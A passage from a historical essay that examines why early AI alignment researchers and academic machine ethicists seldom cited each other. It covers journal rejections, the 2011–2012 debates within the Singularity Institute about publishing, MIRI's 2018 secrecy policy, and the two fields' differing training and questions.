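She should then buy only if the price is below 1/2. Both calculations treat the coin as fair, but the two prices match the two probabilities that philosophers defend. On this approach, Beauty can decide what to do once she knows what she cares about, without settling which probability is right.

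Armstrong recalled three kinds of objection from the referees. Some did not think the paper was important enough. Some were committed to treating the subject as a question about probability and disliked his decision-based approach. Others said he had explained his ideas badly but disagreed about what was wrong.

He later gave his own reason, which was that most philosophers in the area worked on anthropic probability and he was telling them their question was meaningless. He had also not cited work on probability and decision theory that could have supported this claim. He thought academics tended to stay within established topics, and his paper fit none of them.

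These rejections do not show that low academic status was the problem. Armstrong worked at Oxford, and leading philosophy journals usually hide authors' names from referees. His paper was also not about superintelligence, and the seven journals were not the usual venues for machine ethics, so the case shows only how philosophers treated one piece of related work.

Seven rejections are also less surprising than they sound. If each journal accepted one paper in ten at random, all seven would reject a given paper about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The true figure for an unusual paper is probably higher, because referees at different journals may object to the same things. But an unusual approach did not always rule out publication. *The Journal of Philosophy* later published "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares of MIRI that was also on an unorthodox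 decision theory.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai described how reviewers had rejected his paper in cryptography, a more conventional field. As an intern at an industrial research laboratory, he had found a simple improvement to a widely used method, and a former professor helped him write it up for a leading conference. The comments were too short to show him how to improve the paper, and he thought none of the reviewers had understood the main idea. His mentor, an experienced academic, was unsurprised and wanted to discuss where to send it next. The mentor evidently saw such a rejection as routine, even for a paper on an established subject written with an insider's help.

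### Alignment's reputation among academics

Later testimony is better evidence that alignment had low academic status. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the suspicion of alignment to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's main funder also supports much of AI safety research, so the publication has no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's bad reputation.

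Krueger also suggested, in a 2023 post on LessWrong, that some of this reputation came from claims on the site, which led some established academics to think its users were very confident and knew very little. Transformer's examples of such claims include the idea that an AI might base its decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. If so, better credentials would not have entirely changed academics' low opinion of alignment, because it came partly from what they had read.

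Academics also had practical reasons to rely on credentials. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's paper pointed out that anthropic reasoning attracted many cranks. He added that in philosophy generally, even serious amateurs often posted ideas that earlier papers had dealt with or refuted, though he was not sure how common this was in anthropic reasoning. Philosophers could save time by reading only authors whose work had passed review. Dai thought experts could recognise such cranks and amateurs without much effort. He had run a mailing list on anthropic reasoning, and had seen published academics and hobbyists take each other seriously on cryptography forums.

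If academics mostly ignored unreviewed work, status could have kept the literatures apart even if reviewers rejected few alignment papers. Machine ethicists could read *Creating Friendly AI* online from 2001, but an academic who did not know the author might not have bothered. This would help explain why the Andersons did not cite it in 2007. Or they may never have heard of it.

Krueger and Saphra work on machine learning, though, and neither was describing machine ethicists. Machine ethics was also marginal at the main AI conferences for most of the period. Low status in computer science can explain why alignment papers were rare at those conferences before 2016, but it explains less well why the two groups seldom met at small workshops and symposia, which were easier to get into.

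### When alignment work was accepted

Several alignment papers reached venues that machine ethicists used. In 2009, three visiting fellows of the Singularity Institute who were not established academics published in the proceedings of a computing and philosophy conference. Bostrom had met machine ethicists before their first symposium. A workshop on how people and AI systems make decisions, including ethical ones, first took place in Baden-Baden, Germany, in 2002. *A Brief History of Machine Ethics and Related Work* names Bostrom, Colin Allen and both Andersons among its participants, though they may not all have attended in the same year.

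Hibbard also returned to AAAI in January 2015, when he presented a paper on self-modelling agents at its workshop on AI and ethics. At the same workshop, Armstrong had a paper on how an agent's current values can conflict with the values it is meant to learn, and Dennis, Fisher and Winfield published their work on ethical robots. The organisers accepted Hibbard's paper even though he was by then associated with MIRI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide audience by 2015, so the reception may have been warmer than in 2005.

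A philosophy journal had published work on superintelligence before that book. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote an article on the possibility that machines could rapidly design ever more intelligent successors. It appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, according to *Hutter on Singularity*, a blog post by one of the article's respondents. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to 26 contributions about it. His case shows that the subject alone did not prevent publication, but he was already famous among philosophers for his work on consciousness, and an unknown author with the same argument might have had much more trouble.

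### Which records could test the explanation

The most useful records would be the institutes' lists of their submissions before 2020, with the venue, decision and reviewers' comments for each paper. Organisers and editors would need to supply matching records, including how many papers they received and whether reviewers knew the authors' names. Even the number of papers rejected from the 2005 symposium would help. Hibbard's rejection would be unusual if 19 of 21 submissions were accepted, but ordinary if 19 of 60 were.

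Researchers could then compare alignment papers with machine ethics papers by authors of similar experience. They would also need to compare the papers' quality, perhaps by asking new reviewers to assess them without seeing the authors' names. If established academics got similar claims about superintelligence accepted more often than unknown authors did, status would be a likely cause. If both groups had trouble getting such claims accepted, reviewers may have disliked the subject.

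There may have been too few alignment submissions to compare acceptance rates reliably. If machine ethics venues accepted 50% of ordinary papers and only 30% of alignment papers, researchers would need about 93 submissions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Fewer than ten alignment papers are known to have appeared in these venues, and there is no sign that dozens more were rejected. The reviewers' comments would probably be more informative than the acceptance rates.

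Even complete submission records would leave out people who expected rejection and never submitted. Early drafts and private letters could show whether they had given up on academic venues or never wanted to publish there.

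## The view that alignment researchers chose to stay outside academic publishing

Another explanation is that most alignment researchers could have published in academic venues but didn't think it was worth the effort. They already had readers on their own websites and forums, and a journal article meant extra work and a long wait. On this view, machine ethicists missed alignment work because alignment researchers seldom submitted it to the venues machine ethicists read.

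There is more direct evidence for this explanation than for rejection by reviewers, because between 2011 and 2018 staff and supporters of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) argued publicly for and against publishing. Their debate was only about that institute. FHI's researchers could already publish in journals as Oxford academics, and some did.

### The 2011 debate about journals

Muehlhauser made the case for journals in March 2011, before he worked for the institute, in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. He thought that staying out had let its researchers work faster, because they did not have to read hundreds of papers that were mostly useless to them or write in the style that journals expected. But he also thought that academics had not caught up with the institute's ideas because nobody had presented them in academics' language or journals.

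Muehlhauser gave five reasons for the institute to publish in journals. Many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would find the institute more credible if it published journal articles. Its views would also look less like those of a cult. Short articles with proper references could answer common questions, such as why programmers should not simply tell an AI to maximise human happiness. At the time, anyone who asked had to read dozens of blog posts that depended on one another. Journal articles could also attract academics able to help with the research, such as Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who was interested in the same problems but might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might not have wanted to risk his time on unreviewed work. Finally, publication would invite criticism, some of it useful.

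Muehlhauser did not think the institute had rejected journals on principle. He suspected that many people there wanted to publish but lacked the time and know-how, since none seemed to have trained mainly in philosophy. The institute had spent its money on mathematicians and fundraisers instead, which he thought wise. He had never submitted to a philosophy journal himself, but he passed on advice from people who had. They recommended finding a co-author with a university post and a long publication record, and sending a third draft to the philosophers whose work it discussed.

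Some of the institute's supporters did not think highly of the literature they would have to read. One commenter said Yudkowsky should leave the machine ethics papers to someone else and joked that 30% of them were about how an ethics of duties would save the day.

On 10 April Muehlhauser posted the opposite case, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011), which makes four short points. He wrote that articles on websites seemed to have received more attention and done more good than the same authors' journal articles, and that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise. He added that their authors had to get past biased reviewers and editors who disliked new ideas. Finally, he argued that it was easier to influence established academics who had already dealt with these obstacles, as Carl Shulman was doing. When a reader asked for a fuller argument, Muehlhauser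 said he probably would not have time to write one.

When a reader objected that co-writing a journal article was itself a way of publishing in journals, the reply was that academics usually only thanked Shulman in their acknowledgements. Counts of citations and co-authors would miss this help, so alignment researchers may have had slightly more contact with academics than such counts suggest. The discussion does not name the academics, and there is no sign that they worked on machine ethics.

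One commenter suggested a division of labour in which FHI wrote for journals and the Singularity Institute did not. This roughly describes what the two institutes were doing in 2011, though nobody seems to have adopted it as a formal plan.

### The 2012 attack on academic papers

By June 2012 Muehlhauser was running the institute, which had published many papers on Friendly AI over the previous few months. Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong user, then posted eleven reasons why papers were a terrible way to discuss the subject. Vance objected that ideas developed too slowly if researchers had to read, criticise and build on one another's work through papers. Vance did not argue that the institute should stop publishing, since papers could bring prestige in some circles and satisfy grant agencies.

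Vance gave the example of a long critique of the institute that Holden Karnofsky had posted on LessWrong. Yudkowsky replied at similar length in about three weeks. In a journal, the same exchange could have taken a year or more.

Muehlhauser answered on 20 June. The main points of the exchange were:

| Vance's objection | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| Papers take months or years to appear | The institute posted most of its peer-reviewed work as preprints as soon as it was written |
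| People outside universities cannot get papers, and almost nobody reads them | Far more people read the papers on the institutes' own websites than in journals |
| Papers rarely persuade anyone of a philosophical argument | Papers by Yudkowsky and Bostrom had strongly influenced many people who now worked on risks to humanity |
| Papers have little prestige outside a small part of society | The institute cared unusually much about that part |
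| Academia rewards conformity | Many journals were likely to accept the institute's papers, and some already had |
| Reviewers are strict and often wrong | Sometimes, but authors can use the good comments and ignore the rest |
| Ideas about Friendly AI came from conversations and mailing lists | So do the ideas in every new field |

He also rejected Vance's premise, writing that almost all research on Friendly AI took place outside papers, so nobody was waiting for a paper before starting on the next problem. The day before, he had discussed it for three hours with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Anna Salamon. He said they had covered more than they could have in a 20-page paper, because they shared a lot of background that nobody had written up.

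Vance then asked what the papers were for. Muehlhauser named five purposes: to interest talented people who ignored blog posts, to save time on explanations, to gain credibility, to show that the institute could do serious research, and to make its staff write more clearly and connect their claims to other people's findings. He pointed out that he had not thought to list original research, though papers sometimes led to it.

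This exchange is the strongest evidence that alignment researchers chose to work outside academic publishing. The institute's director said that it did its research in conversation and used papers mainly to present the results to outsiders. A machine ethicist who read every paper the institute published would have missed most of its thinking, including the unwritten background that made the rest easier to follow. But the institute was not avoiding journals by then, since its director was defending papers against a supporter who thought them a poor way to discuss ideas.

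### MIRI's explanation in 2016

MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 October 2016, during a fundraiser. Soares, by then its executive director, and Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, probably took part. One person asked how the institute differed from a university department, and why it did not regularly publish its work in journals.

MIRI staff replied that they deliberately chose problems that universities and companies were unlikely to work on, and approached them differently from the nearest academic fields. Both reasons concern how well the research fit the venues, rather than the effort of publishing. A poor fit could have kept MIRI's work out of journals even if its researchers had enjoyed writing for them.

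They also wrote that MIRI's researchers had more freedom than university staff, who have to teach, supervise students, apply for grants and sit on councils. At MIRI, other employees handled most of the grant applications, booked travel to conferences, and formatted and submitted all the publications, so the researchers had more time for research. Their careers also did not depend on publishing as many papers as possible.

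This removed one incentive to publish but also some of the work. If someone else formatted and submitted a paper, the researcher had only to write it and respond to reviewers. Writing could still take a long time. Asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year, one staff member said that MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. The staff member said that two documents had been important to get right, a new agenda on machine learning and the paper "Logical Induction", but that MIRI could have written less and done it faster.

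In the same session, MIRI's staff cited academic approval as evidence of their progress. Asked how a person with only college mathematics could judge the institute's work, they mentioned that MIRI had presented one of its results at a leading AI conference and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "Logical Induction" important. They also acknowledged that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had recently reviewed MIRI and granted it $500,000. Its reviewers had been unimpressed by the early results that led to "Logical Induction". MIRI's researchers did not need to publish for promotion, but the institute still needed outsiders to believe that its research was good.

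### The 2018 decision to keep research private

Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, which it would usually do only if it expected a particular safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described this as a break with the openness of computer science, where researchers routinely posted papers on arXiv first. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision was useful partly because others could learn from its consequences.

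Soares gave several reasons. He called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared its work at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could only convey it in hundreds of pages of notes. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same understanding in three lines of mathematics. Scientists who could wait for Maxwell's equations did not need to read Faraday's notebooks. Soares thought that AI researchers would likewise get little from MIRI's half-finished ideas, and that explaining those ideas would take time away from improving them.

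His next reason was that a better understanding of alignment might help people build more powerful AI. He used two kinds of mathematics to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, and discoveries like it would be safe to share. Probability theory alone does not enable a computer to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that do. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two MIRI's discoveries would resemble, so he preferred to delay their release, possibly for a very long time.

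Soares also thought that secrecy helped researchers think. Many at MIRI held back from ideas whose risks they had not yet considered. When the institute set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long approval process, researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely. He relied on these self-reports and gave no measurements. He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism from outside and persuade donors that its work deserved support, and that MIRI would contribute less to other people's research.

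Those drawbacks were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years before. By 2018 it had more money, and Soares thought that enough other people were working to interest AI researchers in safety. In earlier years MIRI's leaders had considered openness worth the risk, so secrecy cannot explain much of the gap that had developed by 2018. They did sometimes worry about publishing, but they released both logical induction and timeless decision theory. Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the institute had first tried "paranoidly" to check that logical induction was not dangerous, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory.

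MIRI's policy also applied to blogs and forums, so MIRI was not choosing them over journals. According to its *2018 in review* (2019), the policy covered the institute's research overall, although some work stayed public. In a fundraising post that year, MIRI listed recent results on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and mentioned two forthcoming papers. The policy was in force for only about the last year before 2020, and machine ethicists who had not read MIRI's public reports would hardly have noticed it.

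### How much time a paper took

The time publishing takes is the easiest of these reasons to test. In 2012 Muehlhauser said that the institute would not submit to a journal if it required 30 hours of revisions that did not improve the paper. Vance had just heard from a graduate student whose attempt to publish had taken hundreds of hours over a full year. MIRI's full-time staff worked about 40 to 50 hours a week on average in 2016. At that rate, 30 hours of revisions would take one person less than a week, and 300 hours would take six to eight weeks.

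A small institute could reasonably avoid the larger effort. But that effort should be compared with what its researchers would have put into writing anyway. A commenter on Muehlhauser's April 2011 post pointed out that any good article takes time, and asked how much more it takes to make one suitable for a journal. The report on tiling agents took about two months of researchers' time, although no journal had asked for it. Another week of revision would have added modestly to the work on a finished report like that, but ideas that existed only in a forum thread or a conversation still needed most of the work.

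Academic publishing was also harder for some people than for others. Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky found it very difficult to produce carefully organised work with references, so his papers read like long blog posts. The institute depended heavily on Yudkowsky's ideas in its early years, so this difficulty may explain much of its publication record. Muehlhauser had suggested in 2011 that such an author should work with a partner who enjoyed searching the literature. He and Helm did some of this work in their 2012 chapter.

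### Delay

Delay is a weaker reason for staying outside academic publishing. A commenter in April 2011 found that articles in several journals took well over a year on average to appear, and in some cases nearly two. This was less serious for the institute because it usually put its papers online first. Vance's complaint applied more to academic discussion in general than to the institute's own papers.

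The commenters on Muehlhauser's April post discussed the best-known example of research never submitted to a journal, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman posted it on arXiv in 2002 and 2003. Mathematicians studied it there and could use it at once, and only formal recognition was slow. The institute offering a prize for the problem required a published solution to stand unchallenged for some years, so it did not award the prize until 2010, when Perelman turned it down.

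Alignment researchers could have done the same with a preprint and submitted it to a journal when convenient. Readers would not have had to wait for the ideas, and those who wanted a reviewed version would eventually have had one.

### Readers

Muehlhauser and Vance agreed that more people read the institute's work online than in journals, and MIRI's later page counts support them. But who those readers were matters more for the gap with machine ethics, because a few dozen machine ethicists could have made a large difference to citations between the fields, while thousands of LessWrong users could make almost none.

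Muehlhauser thought that many productive people used peer review to decide what to read. He wrote that famous scientists receive several supposed unifications of physics every month, so they need a quick way to choose. A commenter on the April 2011 post argued similarly that someone who knows a subject well can judge an unreviewed paper directly, but a reader from a neighbouring field cannot easily tell whether its author has misrepresented other positions or left out inconvenient work. Machine ethicists would have had this difficulty with much of MIRI's research.

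Vance doubted that this mattered much, and suggested that academics who dismissed the institute for its lack of peer review would have found another reason. Muehlhauser said that he knew of people whom papers had brought into the field, but that he did not have permission to name all of them. He did name Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, neither of whom is a machine ethicist, and thought both had become interested in risks to humanity through Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste".

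Readers' accounts differ on whether people with academic training took this work seriously. A commenter on the April post had just read a Rutgers University philosophy dissertation on how to act when one is unsure what is right. Its author cited three inspirations, John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, and discussed Yudkowsky's at the greatest length, so an academic philosopher could find an unreviewed report and take it seriously. But in a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader with a scientific background recalled dismissing Yudkowsky's ideas for years because of his writing style, and beginning to take the risks of AI seriously only when Bostrom wrote about them.

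Anyone without a university library would also have found machine ethics expensive to follow. According to Vance, journals commonly charged $30 or more for an article, and a research project might need dozens or hundreds. Muehlhauser and Helm's long reference list shows that determined authors could get around the cost, but most people on a forum had no reason to try.

### Freedom of wording

Vance thought that journals also restricted what the institute could say and often forced it into awkward language. Muehlhauser partly agreed about the language. In 2011 he had argued that philosophers already had words for much of what Yudkowsky described in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, so an author would need to use those words or explain why new ones were better.

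Such rules take time to follow, but they have benefits. The commenter who defended peer review as a guide for readers also wrote that it improved papers, because authors had to answer a detailed list of criticisms before publication. Muehlhauser found only some of the reviewers' comments on his two chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses* useful, but he thought they made both chapters much better. He contrasted this kind of writing with a long blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, where he thought readers could interpret every other paragraph in five different ways.

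Authors also did not have to accept every demand. Muehlhauser thought *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, might reject an article by him and Bostrom as too philosophical, in which case they would send it elsewhere. That article may have been the one they published in *Think* in 2014.

### Was the choice free?

Someone who expects rejection may decide not to submit and then explain the decision by saying that journals are slow. Several of the stated reasons for staying out do look partly like predictions of how academics would treat the institute. Muehlhauser's list from April 2011 includes journals' dislike of novelty and the bias of reviewers. Vance thought that reviewers favoured authors from prestigious universities, and that the institute would never have much prestige among academics because most of its people had no such affiliation.

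The risk of rejection also increases the time it takes to publish a paper. Suppose each submission takes 30 hours of revision and a journal accepts one paper in ten. If the decisions are independent, an author will make ten submissions on average, and spend 300 hours, for each accepted paper. If the journal accepts one in two, the average falls to 60 hours. An author who says that journals take too much time may therefore be describing the effect of rejection without mentioning it.

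Asking what these researchers would have done if acceptance had been certain helps separate the two explanations. The institute would probably have published more in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser wanted the credibility, and MIRI's staff wrote four papers for journals in 2013, once the institute had turned to research. In 2018 it would have kept most of its new results private even if journals had welcomed them. The answer for 2016 is less clear, because staff said both that they had spent too long on writing and that their work did not fit the usual venues.

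There is much less evidence for 2001 to 2010. Muehlhauser had only just become involved when he described those years. Yudkowsky had no academic post, published on the institute's website and seems to have had little interest in academic conventions, but there is no record from those years of a decision about journals comparable to the debates of 2011 and 2012. The institute most likely stayed outside academic publishing because it had very few people and nobody there was used to writing for journals, so it would be misleading to call this a deliberate policy.

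### Similar reasons after 2020

Similar arguments continued after 2020. In a 2023 LessWrong post, the AI professor David Krueger described several conversations from the previous year with AI safety researchers outside universities and companies. When he told them to publish at machine learning conferences, they said it was a lot of work and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. He replied that they might be missing people with useful expertise. They then said they did not know how to write such papers and had no time or motivation to learn. Krueger suggested that funders should make them publish results in a form others could understand.

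He also suggested that researchers might benefit from not publishing, because they can control access to their subject when newcomers have to go through them, and they avoid competition from people with more skill or experience. He said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, only considering their incentives. Other participants found this unconvincing, since anyone could read the Alignment Forum. One suggested that researchers might exaggerate the drawbacks of publishing because formatting papers and answering reviewers is boring. Another had reached neuroscientists through blog posts and personal contact, and thought this had worked better than journal articles would have.

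Krueger presented his account as a stylised summary of several conversations, so it cannot show how common each reason was. It concerns machine learning conferences, which few machine ethicists attended before 2020, and it dates from 2022, when academics had become much more interested in AI safety. Still, the reasons he heard were close to those of 2011 and 2012, even though a sympathetic reception had become more likely. This suggests that expected rejection was not the only thing keeping people away.

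Ahmed and co-authors (2024) studied the AI safety community as a whole by analysing four parts of it: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that these helped turn several overlapping groups into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. For example, a student might join a reading group, follow the forums, get career advice there and later take a job at an AI company, while still reading research that other members posted.

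On this account, many researchers may never have compared journals with forums. They learned the subject on a forum, found colleagues there and posted their own work where those colleagues would see it. This fits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum before 2020 reasonably well. But Ahmed and co-authors wrote mainly about a community whose money and influence had grown rapidly by 2022, and they deliberately left parallel communities out of their detailed analysis. They did not compare alignment researchers' submissions with those of machine ethicists, or count the papers that researchers decided not to submit. Their work can explain how a habit of publishing on forums could persist, but not how much of the earlier gap that habit caused.

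## The view that training and research questions decided where people published

A third explanation is that researchers write for the venues their training taught them to respect, because they know what readers there expect and their colleagues give them credit for publishing there. It also holds that people who ask different questions have little reason to share a venue, since each group needs readers who can judge its answers. If both claims are true, the literatures could have stayed apart even if no reviewer had rejected an alignment paper and no alignment researcher had avoided journals.

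If training determined where people published, philosophers who studied alignment should have published in the same venues as other philosophers, and computer scientists in the same venues as other computer scientists. If research questions determined it, people who shared a question should have published in the same venues even when their training differed.

### The authors' training

The table compares six leading authors from each field. The last column gives examples of their venues, not complete lists.

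| Author | Training or earlier work | Workplace | Some venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine ethics** | | | |
| Michael Anderson | Computer science | University of Hartford | AAAI meetings, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* |
| Susan Leigh Anderson | Philosophy | University of Connecticut | The same, with him; *AI & Society* alone |
| James Moor | Philosophy | Dartmouth College | AAAI symposium, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* |
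| Colin Allen | Philosophy | Indiana University | *Ethics and Information Technology*, an Oxford book |
| Wendell Wallach | Computer consulting | Yale University | *AI & Society*, the same Oxford book |
| Ronald Arkin | Robotics | Georgia Institute of Technology | University reports, robotics conferences |
| **Alignment** | | | |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught | Singularity Institute, later MIRI | Institute reports, LessWrong, edited books |
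| Luke Muehlhauser | Information technology | Singularity Institute, later MIRI | LessWrong, an edited book, *Think* |
| Nate Soares | Software engineering | MIRI | Institute reports, an AI workshop |
| Stuart Armstrong | Mathematics | FHI | AI conferences and workshops, LessWrong |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | FHI | *Minds and Machines*, an Oxford book |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science | University of California, Berkeley | AI conferences, a popular book |

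All six machine ethicists worked at universities, and three of them were philosophers. The alignment authors had less in common. Bostrom and Russell had conventional academic careers, while Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had never trained as researchers. Mathematics also mattered much more in alignment, and most of the people with doctorates at MIRI's early workshops had them in mathematics.

Training does not divide the authors neatly, though, because Bostrom could have belonged to either group. He and Bonnie Kaplan started a working group on technology and ethics at Yale, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019). Bostrom left about a year later, and Wallach eventually became chair. Wallach then met Colin Allen at the Baden-Baden workshop on decision-making, and they began planning their work on moral machines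 with Iva Smit, who had started the workshop. Wallach, one of machine ethics' best-known authors, therefore came to the subject through a group that Bostrom, one of alignment's best-known authors, had helped start.

The Andersons' publications show more directly how training can affect where people publish. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the two, lists 16 of their papers and chapters, not counting two written with larger groups. They wrote 12 of the 16 together, sometimes with Chris Armen, and eight of those 12 appeared in AI, computing or robotics venues. Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher, wrote the other four alone, and published one in *AI & Society* and three in the book she and Michael Anderson edited. The list is selective, but it suggests that working with a co-author from another discipline could bring a philosopher's work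 to readers she did not address when writing alone.

In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Muehlhauser also thought that the only real way to learn how philosophers write was to read hundreds of their articles. Philosophers do this as students, but someone from IT or mathematics has to do it as extra work. One commenter suggested working with an academic and adapting the style, content and choice of journal to that person's field.

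### Different starting points

Wallach described the difference between the two fields' questions in the 2019 interview. He, Allen and Smit had drawn a chart that placed machines according to their autonomy and their sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither, and a thermostat has a little of both. "Operational morality" is further along, where designers can foresee almost every situation and program a response to each. When they no longer can, the machine needs a procedure for taking ethics into account, which the three called "functional morality". Full moral agency is at the far end.

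Machine ethicists mostly studied the first steps on this chart and expected progress to be gradual. Friendly AI researchers started near the far end, with very intelligent machines, and asked how to control them. Wallach said machine ethicists also considered such machines, but more as a philosophical matter.

The priorities in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explain why Yudkowsky might have found machine ethics unhelpful. The paper divides Friendly AI into three problems: keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a framework for its goals that would not lead it to wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky thought the first was relatively straightforward in theory and the last was the hardest. He called arguments about what a Friendly AI should value easy, fun and distracting, because good intentions would not matter without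 a technical solution.

Machine ethicists mainly worked on a version of the problem he found distracting. He also objected to their usual answer, which was to give the machine a set of moral principles, because programmers might choose the wrong ones and no proposal he had seen allowed for this. He wanted the machine to work out what people would want on reflection, so that it could include their moral views without a programmer choosing among them.

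Fifteen years later, Lucas Perry, who interviewed Wallach for the Future of Life Institute, similarly suggested that a machine good enough at learning human preferences would also learn people's ethical views. An alignment researcher who believes this has little reason to read about how to program an ethical theory. Wallach did not dispute Perry's description but objected that nobody had such a machine. Before anyone could build one, machines would need to learn what a preference or a norm is and how it applies in different situations, and machine ethicists had already studied such problems.

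Wallach also thought that the two fields' questions were converging by 2019. Alignment researchers had begun to run experiments, but the available systems limited them to ones so simple that he considered them essentially machine ethics experiments. If he was right, the difference in research questions explains the gap between the literatures better for 2005 than for 2019.

Even within alignment, different questions suited different journals. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested *Ethics*, *Utilitas* or *Philosophy and Public Affairs* for papers on what superintelligence implies for moral theory. The commenter thought a paper that used the Singularity Institute's decision theory to develop a new kind of decision network could go to an AI journal, *Management Science* or *Decision Analysis*. For machine ethics, the commenter named four other journals, so the institute could have published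 much more in journals and still seldom reached machine ethicists.

### Rewriting *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

Muehlhauser used *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which has no reference list, to explain what a philosophy journal would expect. He imagined that it was still 2004 and that he and Yudkowsky were rewriting the paper together for publication.

Muehlhauser wrote that the paper's subject was how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically or as people want. He would first connect the paper with the existing literature by citing earlier works, choosing the most suitable of the names then in use and explaining it. A machine ethicist would then have recognised the paper as a rival answer to a familiar question. For example, Yudkowsky's criticism of Asimov's laws would clearly have belonged in that literature, since Roger Clarke had written two articles about those laws in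 the magazine *Computer* in 1993 and 1994.

Muehlhauser next replaced the word "volition". Yudkowsky had introduced it with a story about Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Philosophers could already describe this by saying that Fred wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and that he would choose box B if he were fully informed.

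Philosophers had also built theories of value on this idea. Norlin (1995) described them in a review of a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati. On these theories, a person's good consists roughly of the things she would choose for her own life if she fully understood her circumstances and the different lives open to her. This better-informed version of her is her "Ideal Advisor". With this vocabulary, a machine ethicist could have seen at once which kind of theory Yudkowsky wanted a machine to use.

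Muehlhauser also wanted to separate two ideas that Yudkowsky called "extrapolation". In the story of the boxes, Fred's end stays the same and only his beliefs about how to achieve it change. Likewise, only the means change in another of Yudkowsky's examples, where someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a simpler way after another week of thought.

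In a third example, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not include the killing in Fred's volition, because Fred would reject it if his hatred faded. This time the extrapolation changes what Fred wants as an end. Muehlhauser thought journals would reject a paper that merged these two processes without explaining why.

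The distinction matters for the machines that the Andersons studied. Suppose an elderly patient asks a robot for the wrong pillbox by mistake. If the robot brings the right one, it helps her get what she already wants. If it ignores her present wishes because a wiser version of her would have different ones, it is being paternalistic, even if it predicts those wishes correctly. Yudkowsky saw this danger and advised against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. A machine ethicist would have found his discussion more useful if he had first separated correcting a person's mistake from overriding her present wishes.

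A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suspected that the distinction mattered less for a theory as ambitious as Yudkowsky's than for ordinary human decisions. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful but had left it out because the paper did not explain in enough detail how to carry out the proposal.

Some changes only affected individual words. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where it is hard to predict what a person would want; Muehlhauser would call this "uncertainty". Muehlhauser would also replace "muddle", Yudkowsky's word for wishes that contradict one another, with "inconsistency" or "incoherence". He did not suggest a replacement for "distance", which measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

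Finally, Muehlhauser would cite the existing debates, including the philosopher David Sobel's work on fully informed desires and neuroscientific research on pleasure and desire, which he thought supported Yudkowsky's claim that human wishes are complicated. According to Norlin, one objection in the philosophers' debate was Rosati's argument that a person's good must be connected with what she cares about. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a related difficulty with the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could specify an AI. Yudkowsky asks whether the present Fred would recognise the person he became. A machine ethicist who knew Rosati's paper could have asked whether that person's wishes would still tell a machine what was good for Fred.

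Knowing the established term "idealized preference" helped a commenter on Muehlhauser's post. A quick search for it turned up philosophers' objections to such theories, some of which matched the commenter's own objections to Yudkowsky's. Muehlhauser thought academics might stop reading the 2004 paper when they saw that it did not answer these objections. He did not claim that Yudkowsky had answered them, and suspected that Yudkowsky's theory had more problems than its predecessors because it was more ambitious.

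The comparison with these theories is limited because philosophers used them to define what is good for a person, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that a machine could follow. Some objections to the definition might not apply to the procedure. Muehlhauser's changes would also have helped philosophers more than computer scientists, who would still have wanted to know how to program the procedure.

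### What Yudkowsky wanted from readers

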